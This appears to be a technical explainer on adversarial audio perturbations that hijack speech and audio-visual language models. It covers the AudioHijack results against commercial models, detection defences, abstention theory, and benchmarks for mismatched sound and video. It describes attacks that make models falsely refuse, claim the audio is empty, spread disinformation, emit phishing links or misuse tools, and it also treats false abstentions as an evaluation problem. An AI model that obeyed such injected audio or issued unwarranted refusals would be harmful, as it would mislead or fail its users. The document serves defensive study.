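These rates all measure success across requests. Far less is known about success across recordings, because the researchers picked one 15-second recording at random for each target reply and used it with all 100 requests. Unlike a universal perturbation, the result is specific to that recording, so an attacker has to repeat the optimisation for each new song, which is a small obstacle. The lead author, Meng Chen, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it takes half an hour, according to Futurism.

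The attack is harder with recordings much shorter than 15 seconds, because they leave less room for the perturbation. On Voxtral-Mini, the success rate was at least 63% with 7.5-second recordings and at least 75% with 10-second recordings.

### The Azure and Mistral demonstrations

Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial models through their APIs: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure, and Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small from Mistral AI. They computed the perturbations on open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model, so it is the only one of the three that tests transfer to a different model. The table shows success rates in percent.

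| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditory blindness | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Prompt refusal | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Disinformation | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Persona change | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Tool misuse | 58 | 65 | 41 |

For each misbehaviour, the researchers selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model, so the rates measure how often a working attack also works on another model. An attacker's overall success rate would be lower. The low rate for phishing links on Voxtral-Small makes sense because one wrong character makes a link useless, while a refusal can be worded in many ways.

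Still, 41% for tool misuse on Voxtral-Small is a serious result. It suggests that attackers can use a publicly available encoder to develop attacks on a commercial model built on it, even if the commercial model uses a different language model. Hussain and colleagues found only limited transfer between models, but no two of their models had identical encoders.

Chen and colleagues disclosed the attack to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Mistral didn't respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that in practice developers build models into applications, and that it offers them tools to add further layers of protection.

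That is a fair description of the experiment. The researchers supplied the tool definitions themselves, and they list the lack of tests on integrated platforms and real devices as a limitation. They sent audio files to the models, so Futurism's opening scenario, in which a background video takes over a phone or smart speaker, goes beyond what they tested. Microsoft's reply still addresses only part of the problem. An application can ask the user before it sends an email or downloads a file, but it has no comparable check for a false statement or an unfounded refusal, because these consist entirely of the model's words.

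### What the tested defences achieved

Chen and colleagues adapted several defences, most of them from work on text or speech recognition. They tried the first two on Voxtral-Mini.

| Defence | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Put a warning and examples of injected commands in the prompt | Attack success fell by less than 7 points, except for prompt refusal and phishing links |
| Ask the model whether its reply reflects an injected command | Flagged 28% of attacked replies and 4% of clean ones |
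| Hide some audio tokens and compare the output probabilities | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Distort the sound and compare the output probabilities | AUC below 0.6 |
| Train a classifier on the model's attention weights | Precision 98%, recall 93% |

AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked recording a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that cause an alarm.

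If attacks are rare, most of the self-check's alarms will be false, even with a false-alarm rate of 4%. If 10 of 1,000 recordings contained an attack, the check would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 40 clean recordings. Hiding tokens also raises many false alarms. At the setting where the share of attacks it misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags, both are between 21% and 36%.

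The attention classifier did much better, presumably because AudioHijack deliberately pulls attention toward the recording, which leaves a detectable trace. When Chen and colleagues reduced this pull in an adaptive attack, the classifier's recall fell to 69% and its precision to 90%, while attack success dropped by at most ten points. They tried only this one adjustment. An attacker who optimised directly against the classifier might do better, so 69% is probably an optimistic estimate of recall.

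Sadasivan and co-authors instead tried to destroy the perturbation before it reached the model. They tested the noise for "Hey Qwen" both as the original file and as recorded through the air. Changing the sampling rate by as little as 20% stopped the recorded version completely, but the original file still worked after changes of that size. Noise-reduction software at full strength also stopped the recorded version and left the original with a 70% success rate, but at three-quarters strength it had no effect on either. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, worked best. It blocked the recorded version at every setting, and the original at every setting except the one with the least compression, where half the attempts succeeded.

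These results are encouraging for simple countermeasures, but the researchers didn't measure how much the same processing harms the recognition of ordinary speech, which would decide whether a product could use it. They also expect an attacker who knows about the defence to include it in the optimisation. Their own experience supports this, since shifting a noise in time stopped it working unless they had included such shifts when computing it.

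Compression may not stop AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues didn't test EnCodec, but they used resampling and filtering in the distortion-based detector, and they attribute its poor results to perturbations that survive such processing. A change that resembles echo may be hard to remove, since a compressor designed to preserve how a recording sounds should preserve the echo too.

### Refusals written by the attacker

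Two of the six misbehaviours, auditory blindness and prompt refusal, look like caution. The target replies for auditory blindness were "The audio is empty" and "I'm unable to hear or process audio". For prompt refusal, they were "Sorry, I'm unable to help" and "I can't help with that". The recordings were audible and the requests were ordinary, so these replies are false abstentions, and the attacker chose their wording. These two misbehaviours had the highest success rates on all three commercial models. A likely reason is that the replies are short and models already produce such sentences often, so the perturbation has less to change.

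They were also the hardest to catch by asking the model. In the self-check, Voxtral-Mini almost never flagged them. Chen and colleagues explain that a reply that only declines a request still looks compatible with what the user wanted. A person would probably make the same mistake. A user told that the audio is empty will probably blame the upload, and one told "I can't help with that" may assume the request broke a rule.

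An attacker could use this to prevent a record of something, for example by stopping an assistant from summarising a meeting. The attacker may need to control only a small part of the recording. The researchers tested this on Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, by altering only 15 seconds of longer clips to cause auditory blindness. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in one-minute clips and 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised their success rate to 89%.

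An attacker can also use sound to silence a speech model, or to make it ignore its written instruction and do a different task. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes universal sound segments that do either with success rates above 95%. Some segments work only when the speaker is of a certain gender or speaks a certain language. If a model kept failing to answer women, its developer would probably suspect biased training data before suspecting an attack.

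A refusal under attack is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the manipulation, unless the attack's objective is known. A reply that the sound seems distorted may well reflect something the model detected if the attacker optimised for "violin", but if the attacker optimised for "I'm unable to hear or process audio", that kind of reply shows only that the attack worked. When nobody knows the objective, a user could keep the recording in the conversation and ask something that doesn't depend on it, such as the sum of two and two. A model that has merely found the recording unusable should still answer. AudioHijack's perturbations are designed to produce the same reply whatever the user asks, so an injected refusal might well appear in response to this question too, although Chen and colleagues tested only ordinary requests.

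## What it means to recognise a manipulated input and decline to answer

Suppose someone replaces the soundtrack of a fire engine video with sea waves and gulls, the pairing that Chowdhury and colleagues use to illustrate mismatched audio. A user gives the clip to an audio-visual language model and asks, "Is the siren on?" If the model replies "I can't tell", it may have noticed the swap. Alternatively, it may decline most questions about sound, or it may have failed to make out anything.

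### Five reactions that can occur separately

| Reaction | Meaning | How it can occur alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal representation | A pattern in the model's vectors consistently separates altered clips from intact ones | The model still answers "Yes", as confidently as it would for the intact clip |
| Lower confidence | The model gives its answer a lower probability, or words it less firmly, than it would for the intact clip | The sea sounds make "lifeboat" more likely, so "fire engine" falls from 0.95 to 0.75, but the model still answers "fire engine" without comment |
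| Flagging | The model states that the recording seems altered | Its developer told it to add "the sound may have been edited" to every answer |
| Abstention | The model declines because the evidence is missing, contradictory or untrustworthy | The user asks for the engine's number plate, which no frame shows |
| Safety refusal | The model declines because fulfilling the request would do harm | The user asks how to disable the engine's brakes |

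In the last three examples, the model would react the same way to the original soundtrack, so its reaction isn't evidence that it noticed the swap. A reaction can count as recognition only if it disappears when the manipulation is removed. Even that isn't sufficient, because AudioHijack made models produce refusals that the attacker had written.

A model can also correct the question without flagging the recording as altered. Asked "What colour is the engine with the wailing siren?", it might reply that there is no siren. That is true of the altered clip, but the model hasn't raised the possibility that someone replaced the sound.

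### Looking for a signal inside the model

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal of conflict in eight open models. They left their 500 film clips unaltered and put one false detail into the question, such as a blue shirt instead of a maroon one. Their results therefore concern misleading questions, not manipulated sound or video.

They trained a probe, a small classifier that receives the model's internal vector $h$ at the last position of the input and estimates whether the question contains a false detail:

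$$P(\text{false detail} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. For visual details, the best probes were right 77% to 86% of the time on seven of the models. The eighth, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, reached 99% at its second layer, which the researchers considered uninformative and left out of some comparisons.

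Part of this accuracy comes from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that used only the words was right 73% of the time. After the researchers removed from the vectors whatever the wording could predict, the seven models' probes scored 77% to 81% for visual details and 65% to 70% for sounds. Two-thirds of the examples contained no false detail, so if these are plain accuracies, a probe that always answered "no false detail" would score 67%. The evidence for an internal signal is therefore moderate for visual details and very weak for sounds.

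Most of the models seldom rejected the false detail in their answers, but it sometimes affected how they ranked the answer options. In the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the correct rejection option ranked second on 23.0% of the misleading questions, compared with 15.2% of the matching questions without a false detail. A user who sees only the chosen answer would miss this difference.

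*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes a related gap. The researchers translated the vectors at the audio positions into words from the model's own output vocabulary. By this measure, the models represented the meaning of the sound 61.4% of the time. But when the pictures conflicted with the sound, only 23% of Qwen2.5-Omni's captions described the sound faithfully, compared with 60% for ordinary clips. This is evidence that a model can represent the sound without reporting it, but not that it represents the conflict, because it could have vectors for "gulls" and for "fire engine" without comparing them.

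Neither study used optimised perturbations, and one aimed at the encoder could remove the very information that such a signal depends on.

### When declining is the right response

The right response to the fire engine clip depends on the question. If the user asks "What vehicle is this?", the pictures show the answer, and a good response is "A fire engine, though the soundtrack sounds like the seaside." Declining would be a false abstention. If the user asks "Is the siren on?", the sound needed to answer is gone. Flashing lights would be a hint, but an engine can drive with its lights on and its siren off, so the model should say it can't tell.

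The model should also avoid overclaiming when it flags a clip. A fire engine parked on a seafront with its siren off would sound the same as this one. The model has grounds to say that the sound doesn't seem to come from the engine, but not that the video is fake.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) gives a more formal rule. Each test item starts with a video, a sound and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the researchers then replace one, two or all three. Two annotators identify what each source depicts on its own and choose the answer with more support than any other. If support is tied or contradictory, or no source is clear, they choose abstention. A third annotator settles disagreements.

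This rule works well when two sources agree and a third differs, but less well when all three disagree. Suppose the video shows a fire engine, the audio is of waves, the description is about a guitar, and the question is "What is it used for?" If "putting out fires" is the only listed answer that fits any of the three, the list suggests that the video is the original. Without the list, a model cannot determine which source is the original, and abstaining would be reasonable. Yet when two sources had been replaced, the annotators chose abstention for fewer than 4% of the questions.

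Al Nazi and colleagues also asked two versions of Qwen3-Omni the questions without a list of answers. With two sources replaced, accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points. They conclude that the listed answers make the task easier for models. Another likely reason is that replacing the sources made some of these questions impossible to answer.

Counting wrong answers, wrong abstentions and missed abstentions separately is more informative than giving a single score. Chowdhury and colleagues accept both "the video and question are mismatched" and "None of the above", so a model gets the same credit for declining as for identifying the problem.

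### Chow's rule

Whether to answer also depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognition in a system for reading characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule for rejecting an input. In the rule's usual form, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and $c$ for an abstention.

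If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. The model should therefore answer only if

$$1 - p < c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.3$, the threshold for answering is 0.7. If "fire engine" has a probability of 0.8, the model should answer, because answering has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. If "the siren is on" has a probability of 0.6, the model should abstain, because answering has an expected loss of 0.4.

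The value of $c$ depends on the use. If a user loses three minutes to checking when the model abstains and ten minutes when it makes an error, $c$ is 0.3. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a value of $c$ that can differ for each input, which makes sense here because a wrong answer about a siren matters more to an emergency dispatcher than to someone captioning holiday videos. With four possible answers, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so abstaining is never worthwhile when $c$ is above 0.75.

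The rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability of being right. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 0.8 confidence are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities aren't available in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

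An error in a model's confidence matters only if it puts the answer on the wrong side of the threshold, and an attacker may cause such errors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with $c = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. But suppose a perturbation makes the model answer "lifeboat" with 0.85 confidence, when such answers are right only 5% of the time. The model would answer because its estimated expected loss, 0.15, is below $c$, but the actual expected loss is 0.95.

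A model can have this problem and still appear well calibrated on average. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. If one clip in 1,000 is manipulated and the attack leaves confidence unchanged, even getting every manipulated clip wrong raises this average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

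Published confidence figures don't always measure confidence in a factual answer. Al Nazi and colleagues give the model five options, one of which is abstention, and use either the highest probability among them or the probability of the option the model chose. Hussain and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the model's reply and convert the average back into a probability. With either method, a model that is certain it should reply "I can't tell" gets a high confidence score.

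### Risk and coverage

Researchers often don't know $c$, so they try many thresholds. For each one, they report coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions about fire engine clips, 60 with 0.95 confidence, 20 with 0.8 and 20 with 0.5. It is well calibrated, so 3, 4 and 10 of the answers in these groups are wrong. The last column uses $c = 0.3$.

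| The model answers | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100% | 17% | 17 |
| At 0.8 confidence or more | 80% | 8.75% | 13 |
| Only at 0.95 confidence | 60% | 5% | 15 |

The middle policy has the lowest total penalty, as Chow's threshold of 0.7 predicts. The strictest policy has the lowest risk, but it withholds 16 correct answers to avoid another 4 errors. Evaluations should always report coverage alongside risk, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a risk of zero.

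Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate at different thresholds. In the example, we can predict without knowing the correct answers that rejecting the 20 answers with 0.5 confidence should remove about ten errors. Checking this prediction against labelled clips is a good test of calibration. If a perturbation made 90% of the answers wrong in every confidence group, the risk would be 90% at all three thresholds, and raising the threshold would only reduce the number of answers.

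Al Nazi and colleagues summarise risk at all levels of coverage as the area under a curve, where lower is better. The area depends on how many errors the model makes and how well its confidence separates them from correct answers. A model that rarely errs can therefore score well even if its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

### Rare manipulations and false alarms

A detector could check each clip before the model answers. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is manipulated, and the detector catches 95% of the manipulated clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 100,000 clips, 100 are manipulated and 99,900 are not. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

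$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one intact clip in 1,000.

With $c = 0.3$, the model should still answer after such an alarm under Chow's rule, assuming it is right on 90% of intact clips, including those that cause false alarms, and always wrong on manipulated ones. The clip still has a 98.1% chance of being intact, so the probability of a correct answer is $0.981 \times 0.9 \approx 0.88$, well above the threshold of 0.7.

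The alarm would justify abstaining only if more than about one clip in 67 were manipulated. That could happen where attackers have a strong motive, such as when people submit videos to support insurance claims. An alarm can still be useful when attacks are rare, since a clip that triggers it is about 19 times as likely to be manipulated as the average clip. A short note to the user or a second check is much less disruptive than a refusal, although users may learn to ignore a note that is wrong 98% of the time.

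### Counting abstentions separately

Attack success rate hides whether the model abstained. In the definition that Hussain and colleagues use, $a_i^\star$ is the correct answer to question $i$, and $\hat a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the model's answers before and after the attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat a_i = a_i^\star \text{ and } \tilde a_i \neq a_i^\star\}}{\#\{i : \hat a_i = a_i^\star\}}$$

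Changing a correct answer of "fire engine" to "I can't tell" raises the numerator by one, just as changing it to "lifeboat" does. Scoring the written descriptions of AVSD clips has the same problem, since the judge model would presumably mark a description as incorrect if it reported distorted sound and left out the scene.

The reported successes may include few abstentions, because AVQA is a multiple-choice test and models may rarely decline when given a list of answers to choose from.

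A better method is to give the model intact and manipulated versions of the same clips and count correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers for each version. The table shows invented results for three models and 100 clips. After the attack, the pictures still contain enough information to answer every question, so abstaining is never the ideal response. The attack success rates assume that the model never correctly answers a question under attack that it missed on the intact clip.

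| Model | Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Intact | 80 | 5 | 15 | |
| A | Perturbed | 20 | 5 | 75 | 75% |
| B | Intact | 80 | 5 | 15 | |
| B | Perturbed | 20 | 65 | 15 | 75% |
| C | Intact | 22 | 65 | 13 | |
| C | Perturbed | 20 | 65 | 15 | 9% |

Models A and B have the same attack success rate, but A misleads the user on 75 clips and B on 15. Model C has by far the lowest rate, but only because it declines most questions whether or not the clip is perturbed. B and C look identical on the perturbed clips, so results on the intact clips are needed to show that B abstains in response to the attack.

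With $c = 0.3$, the loss on perturbed clips is 76.5 for A and 34.5 for both B and C. On intact clips, it is 16.5 for A and B, and 32.5 for C. If only one clip in 1,000 is manipulated, A and B have almost the same average loss, and C's is nearly twice as large. For someone whom an attacker has singled out, the loss on perturbed clips matters more than this average, and B is clearly better than A.

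Flags should be counted separately, because a model can flag a clip and still answer correctly. Safety refusals and garbled output should also be kept apart from abstentions. Al Nazi and colleagues exclude replies from their accuracy figures when they can't extract a choice. That is reasonable for ordinary tests, but some attacks on video models produced strings such as "666666", and excluding those would make the attacks look weaker.

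If the manipulation removes the evidence, the same three counts mean something different. For "Is the siren on?" with the replaced soundtrack, an abstention is the right response, and a "yes" that matches the original recording is a lucky guess. Researchers therefore have to decide whether each question is still answerable from the altered clip, and report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

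## Tests with mismatched, missing and unanswerable inputs

Researchers can test whether a model detects a swapped or missing track by making the change themselves and counting the responses that point it out. They don't need the model's weights, so they can test commercial models too. Three such benchmarks, AVTrustBench, AVHBench and AVID, contain no adversarial perturbations, so their results don't show how a model would respond to one.

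### How AVTrustBench works

The fire engine and the gulls come from AVTrustBench, which Chowdhury and colleagues published in January 2025. It has about 600,000 items, most of them made by altering clips and questions from existing collections. About 350,000 items belong to its "Adversarial attack" suite and 42,000 to its missing-track suite. The rest test whether a model can follow the order of events and match sounds to their sources.

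Scripts made many of the changes. They removed the right option from a question by replacing it with another answer of the same kind, such as "black" for "brown". For irrelevant options, they picked words from an unrelated category. One sample question, on whether a flute is more rhythmic than a cello, has the options "calculator", "statue", "rag", "kiln" and "None of the above". They swapped tracks using a hand-made list of unrelated things. When they deleted a track, they left the original correct answer among the options.

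The researchers asked the questions in two settings. In the base setting, they gave the model no hint that it could reject the options. In the instruction setting, they added "None of the above" to the options, or told the model to reply with it if no option was correct. GPT-4 interpreted replies that simple text matching couldn't assign to an option.

The researchers ask each question once per option, rotating the order of the options, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over question types. The first four rows use clips from AVQA, and the last two use clips from Music-AVQA.

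| What is wrong | GPT-4o, base | GPT-4o, instruction | VideoLLaMA 2, base | VideoLLaMA 2, instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right option missing | 6.8 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| All options irrelevant | 9.2 | 37.3 | 5.7 | 34.1 |
| Video swapped | 12.3 | 31.2 | 6.7 | 26.3 |
| Sound swapped | 9.9 | 27.6 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Video missing | 10.7 | 52.5 | 7.9 | 47.6 |
| Sound missing | 8.1 | 49.1 | 6.6 | 43.8 |

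All 13 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't cover newer models. GPT-4o had the highest instruction score on all six tasks, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The weakest model, VAST, rejected 10.4% of the items with swapped sound.

Telling the model that it can reject a question makes a large difference. With the sound deleted, GPT-4o objected to 8.1% of the questions unprompted and rejected 49.1% when told that it could. People rarely tell a model that their question may have no answer, so the base setting is closer to ordinary use.

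GPT-4o's rejection rate also varied with the type of question. With the instruction, it rejected the swapped video on 43.65% of "existential" questions, which ask what is present, but on only 22.94% of questions about timing or order. For swapped sound, the figures were 40.27% and 18.76%. The model probably often objected because the question mentioned something it couldn't find in the clip. If it had been comparing the soundtrack with the pictures, the type of question should have made little difference, because the researchers swapped the tracks in the same way for all types.

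### A model that always objects

The correct response to every item in these six tasks is to object, so a model that always replied "None of the above" would score 100%. To detect such a model, a test has to compare the share $H$ of altered clips that the model rejects with the share $F$ of intact clips that it rejects. AVTrustBench measures only $H$, and Chowdhury and colleagues describe no matching set of intact clips for its adversarial tasks.

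Two tasks about the order of events come closest to a comparison. In one, the researchers join two clips and ask what happened first, with the right order among the options. In the other, they also swap the two clips' audio, so the model should object. GPT-4o scored 38.4% on the first task and 30.7% on the second. It didn't always object, because a model that did would fail the first task. But its errors on that task also include choosing the wrong order, so we can't tell from the 38.4% how often it rejected a valid question.

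The score expected from guessing is also unclear. The questions have two to five options. With four options, a model that guesses afresh for each ordering has a $(1/4)^4$ chance, or 0.4%, of being right in all four. But a model that picks an option arbitrarily and keeps it in every ordering would score 25%. GPT-4o's choices were stable, since its score on swapped sound was 27.6% under strict scoring and only slightly higher, 30.4%, when one ordering was scored. That rules out fresh guesses, but a model can have a stable preference without detecting the swap.

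The task with irrelevant options gives another reason for caution. When told that it could reject the options, GPT-4o did so consistently on only 37.3% of these items, although a reader can see without playing the clip that "kiln" doesn't answer a question about a flute. Poor audio or visual processing can't explain this failure. Either the model strongly tends to choose from whatever list it gets, or something went wrong in preparing the items or interpreting the replies. Any of these problems could also lower its score on swapped tracks, so a low score there doesn't show that the model failed to perceive the mismatch.

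Some sample questions also have a flawed answer key:

- For the task with the right option missing, one sample asks whether the instrument on the right is louder than the one on the left and offers both "yes" and "no". If the clip shows two such instruments, one of the options should be right.
- For swapped sound, another sample asks "Where is the performance?" and offers "indoor". The untouched pictures would normally show whether that is correct, so rejecting the options could be a false abstention.
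- For deleted sound, a third sample asks "Is there a voiceover?" Taken literally, "no" is correct, but the benchmark requires the model to object.

The researchers say they removed questions answerable from one track alone, and they checked 500 random items from each suite by hand, so such cases may be rare. People also found the tasks easy, scoring 91.27% on a sample with equal numbers of items that GPT-4o got right and wrong.

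All 13 models did better on swapped video than on swapped sound. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that models are better at detecting anomalies in pictures, but the models may simply be relying on the pictures without comparing them with the sound. After a video swap, the question still fits the original scene but not the new pictures. If it asks about a guitar and the pictures show a man unboxing a parcel, a model that ignores the soundtrack can still object. After a sound swap, the question still fits the pictures, so the same model has no reason to object.

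Missing tracks were easier to notice than swapped ones. On the music clips, where the researchers ran both tests, GPT-4o rejected 49.1% of the items with deleted sound and an average of 29.9% of those with swapped sound. A few lines of ordinary software could flag an empty track before the model runs, but no comparable check exists for a clear soundtrack that belongs to another scene.

The wording of the instruction matters less than whether there is one. Chowdhury and colleagues tried nine versions on VideoLLaMA 2, and the model's average score on the four adversarial tasks ranged from 22.5% to 26.2%. The version they used for their main results scored highest, so those results slightly overstate the model's performance.

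### Imagined sights and sounds

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) includes the comparison that AVTrustBench lacks. It tests for two kinds of error, called cross-modal hallucinations. A model may claim to see a bell that it can only hear, or to hear a screen that is visible but silent.

To find such cases, they took captioned video clips and had an image-tagging program list the visible objects. GPT-4 then used the captions and tags to sort the contents of each clip into things seen and heard, seen but silent, or heard but out of view. Human annotators corrected the results. The researchers also swapped the soundtracks of some clips to create more conflicts, and ended up with 1,106 original and 1,030 altered videos.

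They asked three yes-or-no questions: whether an object is visible, whether it is making a sound, and whether the sound and video match. For each question, "yes" is correct half the time. With equal numbers of matched and mismatched clips, accuracy on the third question is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2},$$

where $H$ is the share of mismatched clips that the model calls mismatched and $F$ is the share of matched clips that it calls mismatched. A model that always objects has $H = F = 1$ and scores 50%, as does a model that never objects.

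The table shows accuracy in percent, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Model | Is it visible? | Is it making a sound? | Do sound and video match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-InstructBLIP | 18.1 (46.9) | 16.3 (77.0) | 15.1 (52.6) |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3 (86.7) | 50.0 (99.3) | 50.0 (100) |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 (99.9) | 50.2 (100) | 50.0 (100) |
| ChatBridge | 52.9 (77.6) | 32.8 (14.8) | 29.9 (13.0) |
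| PandaGPT | 58.5 (82.3) | 61.3 (75.5) | 51.2 (16.8) |
| OneLLM | 53.7 (63.1) | 44.3 (55.0) | 60.1 (53.9) |

Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost everything, so its answers contain almost no information about the clips. PandaGPT mostly answered "no" to the third question, which asked whether sound and video matched. It answered "yes" for 18.1% of the matched clips and, judging by its overall share of "yes" answers, about 15.5% of the mismatched ones. A test with only mismatched clips would have given it a score of about 84.5%, even though it also answered "no" for 81.9% of the matched clips.

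AVTrustBench also tested PandaGPT, which rejected only 13.5% of the items with swapped sound, compared with 84.5% in the other benchmark. The clips and questions differ, but PandaGPT's answers changed so little between matched and mismatched clips that the wording of the question is the most likely cause of the gap.

X-InstructBLIP's results are suspicious. Its figures for the first question imply that it said "yes" for 15% of the visible objects and 79% of the invisible ones. A model that couldn't tell the difference would say "yes" about equally often for both. Reversing its answers would give 82%, the best score in the column. A fault in the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than a model that recognizes which objects are visible but gives the opposite answer.

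The name "cross-modal hallucination" implies that one track causes the false claims about the other. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing the track the question wasn't about. PandaGPT's rate of "yes" answers for invisible objects, calculated as above, was about 74% with sound and 59% without it. This suggests that the sound caused some of the false claims, but that about four-fifths of all the false claims would probably have occurred without it.

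Two of the models, PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA, had no sound in their training data. Their developers used an encoder that represents sounds and pictures in a shared space, and hoped the language model would understand the sounds too. When Kim and colleagues replaced the clips with written descriptions, the accuracy of Video-LLaMA's language model rose from about 50% to 67.2% on visible objects and 62.3% on sounds, even though the descriptions came from two other models and contained errors. So some of the mistakes come from how audio and video reach the language model, but others remain when it receives plain text.

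Specialised models did better. The video-only model PLLaVA reached 81.5% on visible objects, and the audio-only model LTU reached 67.2% on sounds. LTU's score suggests that deciding which objects are silent is difficult even without distracting pictures. Kim and colleagues concentrated on environmental sounds rather than speech, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle a voice that contradicts the pictures.

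*When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) introduces a later benchmark that uses muted and replaced sounds. In one example, the researchers mute a cello in a video and ask whether there is a cello sound. The models shown, including Baichuan-Omni, rely on the images and fail to notice that the sound is missing. Correctly answering "no" would show that a model had used the audio, but not that it had detected a manipulation.

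### Gemini and Qwen on conflicting sound

Most of these models are old, and newer ones do better. *AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from AudioHijack's) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni in April 2026. It altered only the sound and left the video unchanged.

They added eight kinds of conflict. In videos with a speaker on screen, they either gave a man a woman's voice, replaced the speech with words that didn't match the lips, shifted the sound by half a second or more, or faded it as if the speaker were walking away. In videos with a voice-over, they either replaced the narration with something unrelated, such as a cooking lesson over footage of a triathlon, or put conflicting sounds behind it. In videos without speech, they added either rain to an indoor scene or sad music to a cheerful one.

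The benchmark has 78,722 short clips, which average 15 seconds, and 11,200 longer videos, which average about four minutes. Half of the clips contain a conflict, and three-quarters of the longer videos contain at least one. The researchers kept 10,634 clips and 1,561 longer videos for testing. In each prompt, they defined "inconsistency" and listed the eight kinds before asking whether the video contained one.

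The table shows how often the models were right, in percent. The last column measures how well they located the conflicts in time.

| Model | Short clips | Longer videos | Overlap in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7 | 84.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 81.6 | 24.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 60.5 | 63.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6 | 75.3 | 9.1 |
| Video-SALMONN 2, 72B | 51.5 | 25.0 | – |
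| Always "inconsistent" | 50 | 75 | – |
| Always "consistent" | 50 | 25 | – |

The short clips are the better test because they are balanced. An accuracy of 69.7% means that $H$ exceeds $F$ by 39 percentage points, since rearranging the formula gives $H - F = 2 \times 0.697 - 1$. Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore tell altered soundtracks from intact ones to a useful degree. For Qwen3-Omni, the difference is only about 5 points. (Another table in the paper lists its accuracy as 55.7%, which would make the difference 11 points.)

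The scores on longer videos overstate how well the models detect conflicts, because about three quarters of the videos are altered. Qwen3-Omni scored 75.3%, almost exactly what it would get by calling every video inconsistent. Video-SALMONN 2 scored 25.0% because it almost never reported a conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points higher than a model that always answered "inconsistent" would, but its accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of errors it made. They could all be misses, on about 20% of the altered videos, all false alarms, on about 60% of the intact ones, or a mix of the two.

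Chen and colleagues also plotted the rate of detected conflicts against the rate of false alarms. Before training on AVID, only the two Gemini models detected many conflicts while raising few false alarms. The open models tended to flag either too many clips or too few.

When altered clips are rare, nearly all the clips Gemini flags would be intact. Its accuracy on short clips fits a model that flags 70% of altered clips and 31% of intact ones. At those rates, if one clip in 1,000 were altered, only about one flagged clip in 440 would be an altered one.

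A model may also answer "inconsistent" for the wrong reason. When Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported a conflict in a short clip, it named the right kind of conflict, out of eight, 57.1% of the time. The researchers used only certain kinds for each type of scene, so a model could recognise whether a clip had a visible speaker, a voice-over or no speech, and then guess among the kinds that fit. It would be right about 38% of the time if all eight kinds were equally common. The 57.1% is therefore more modest than it seems beside the 12.5% expected from random choice among all eight.

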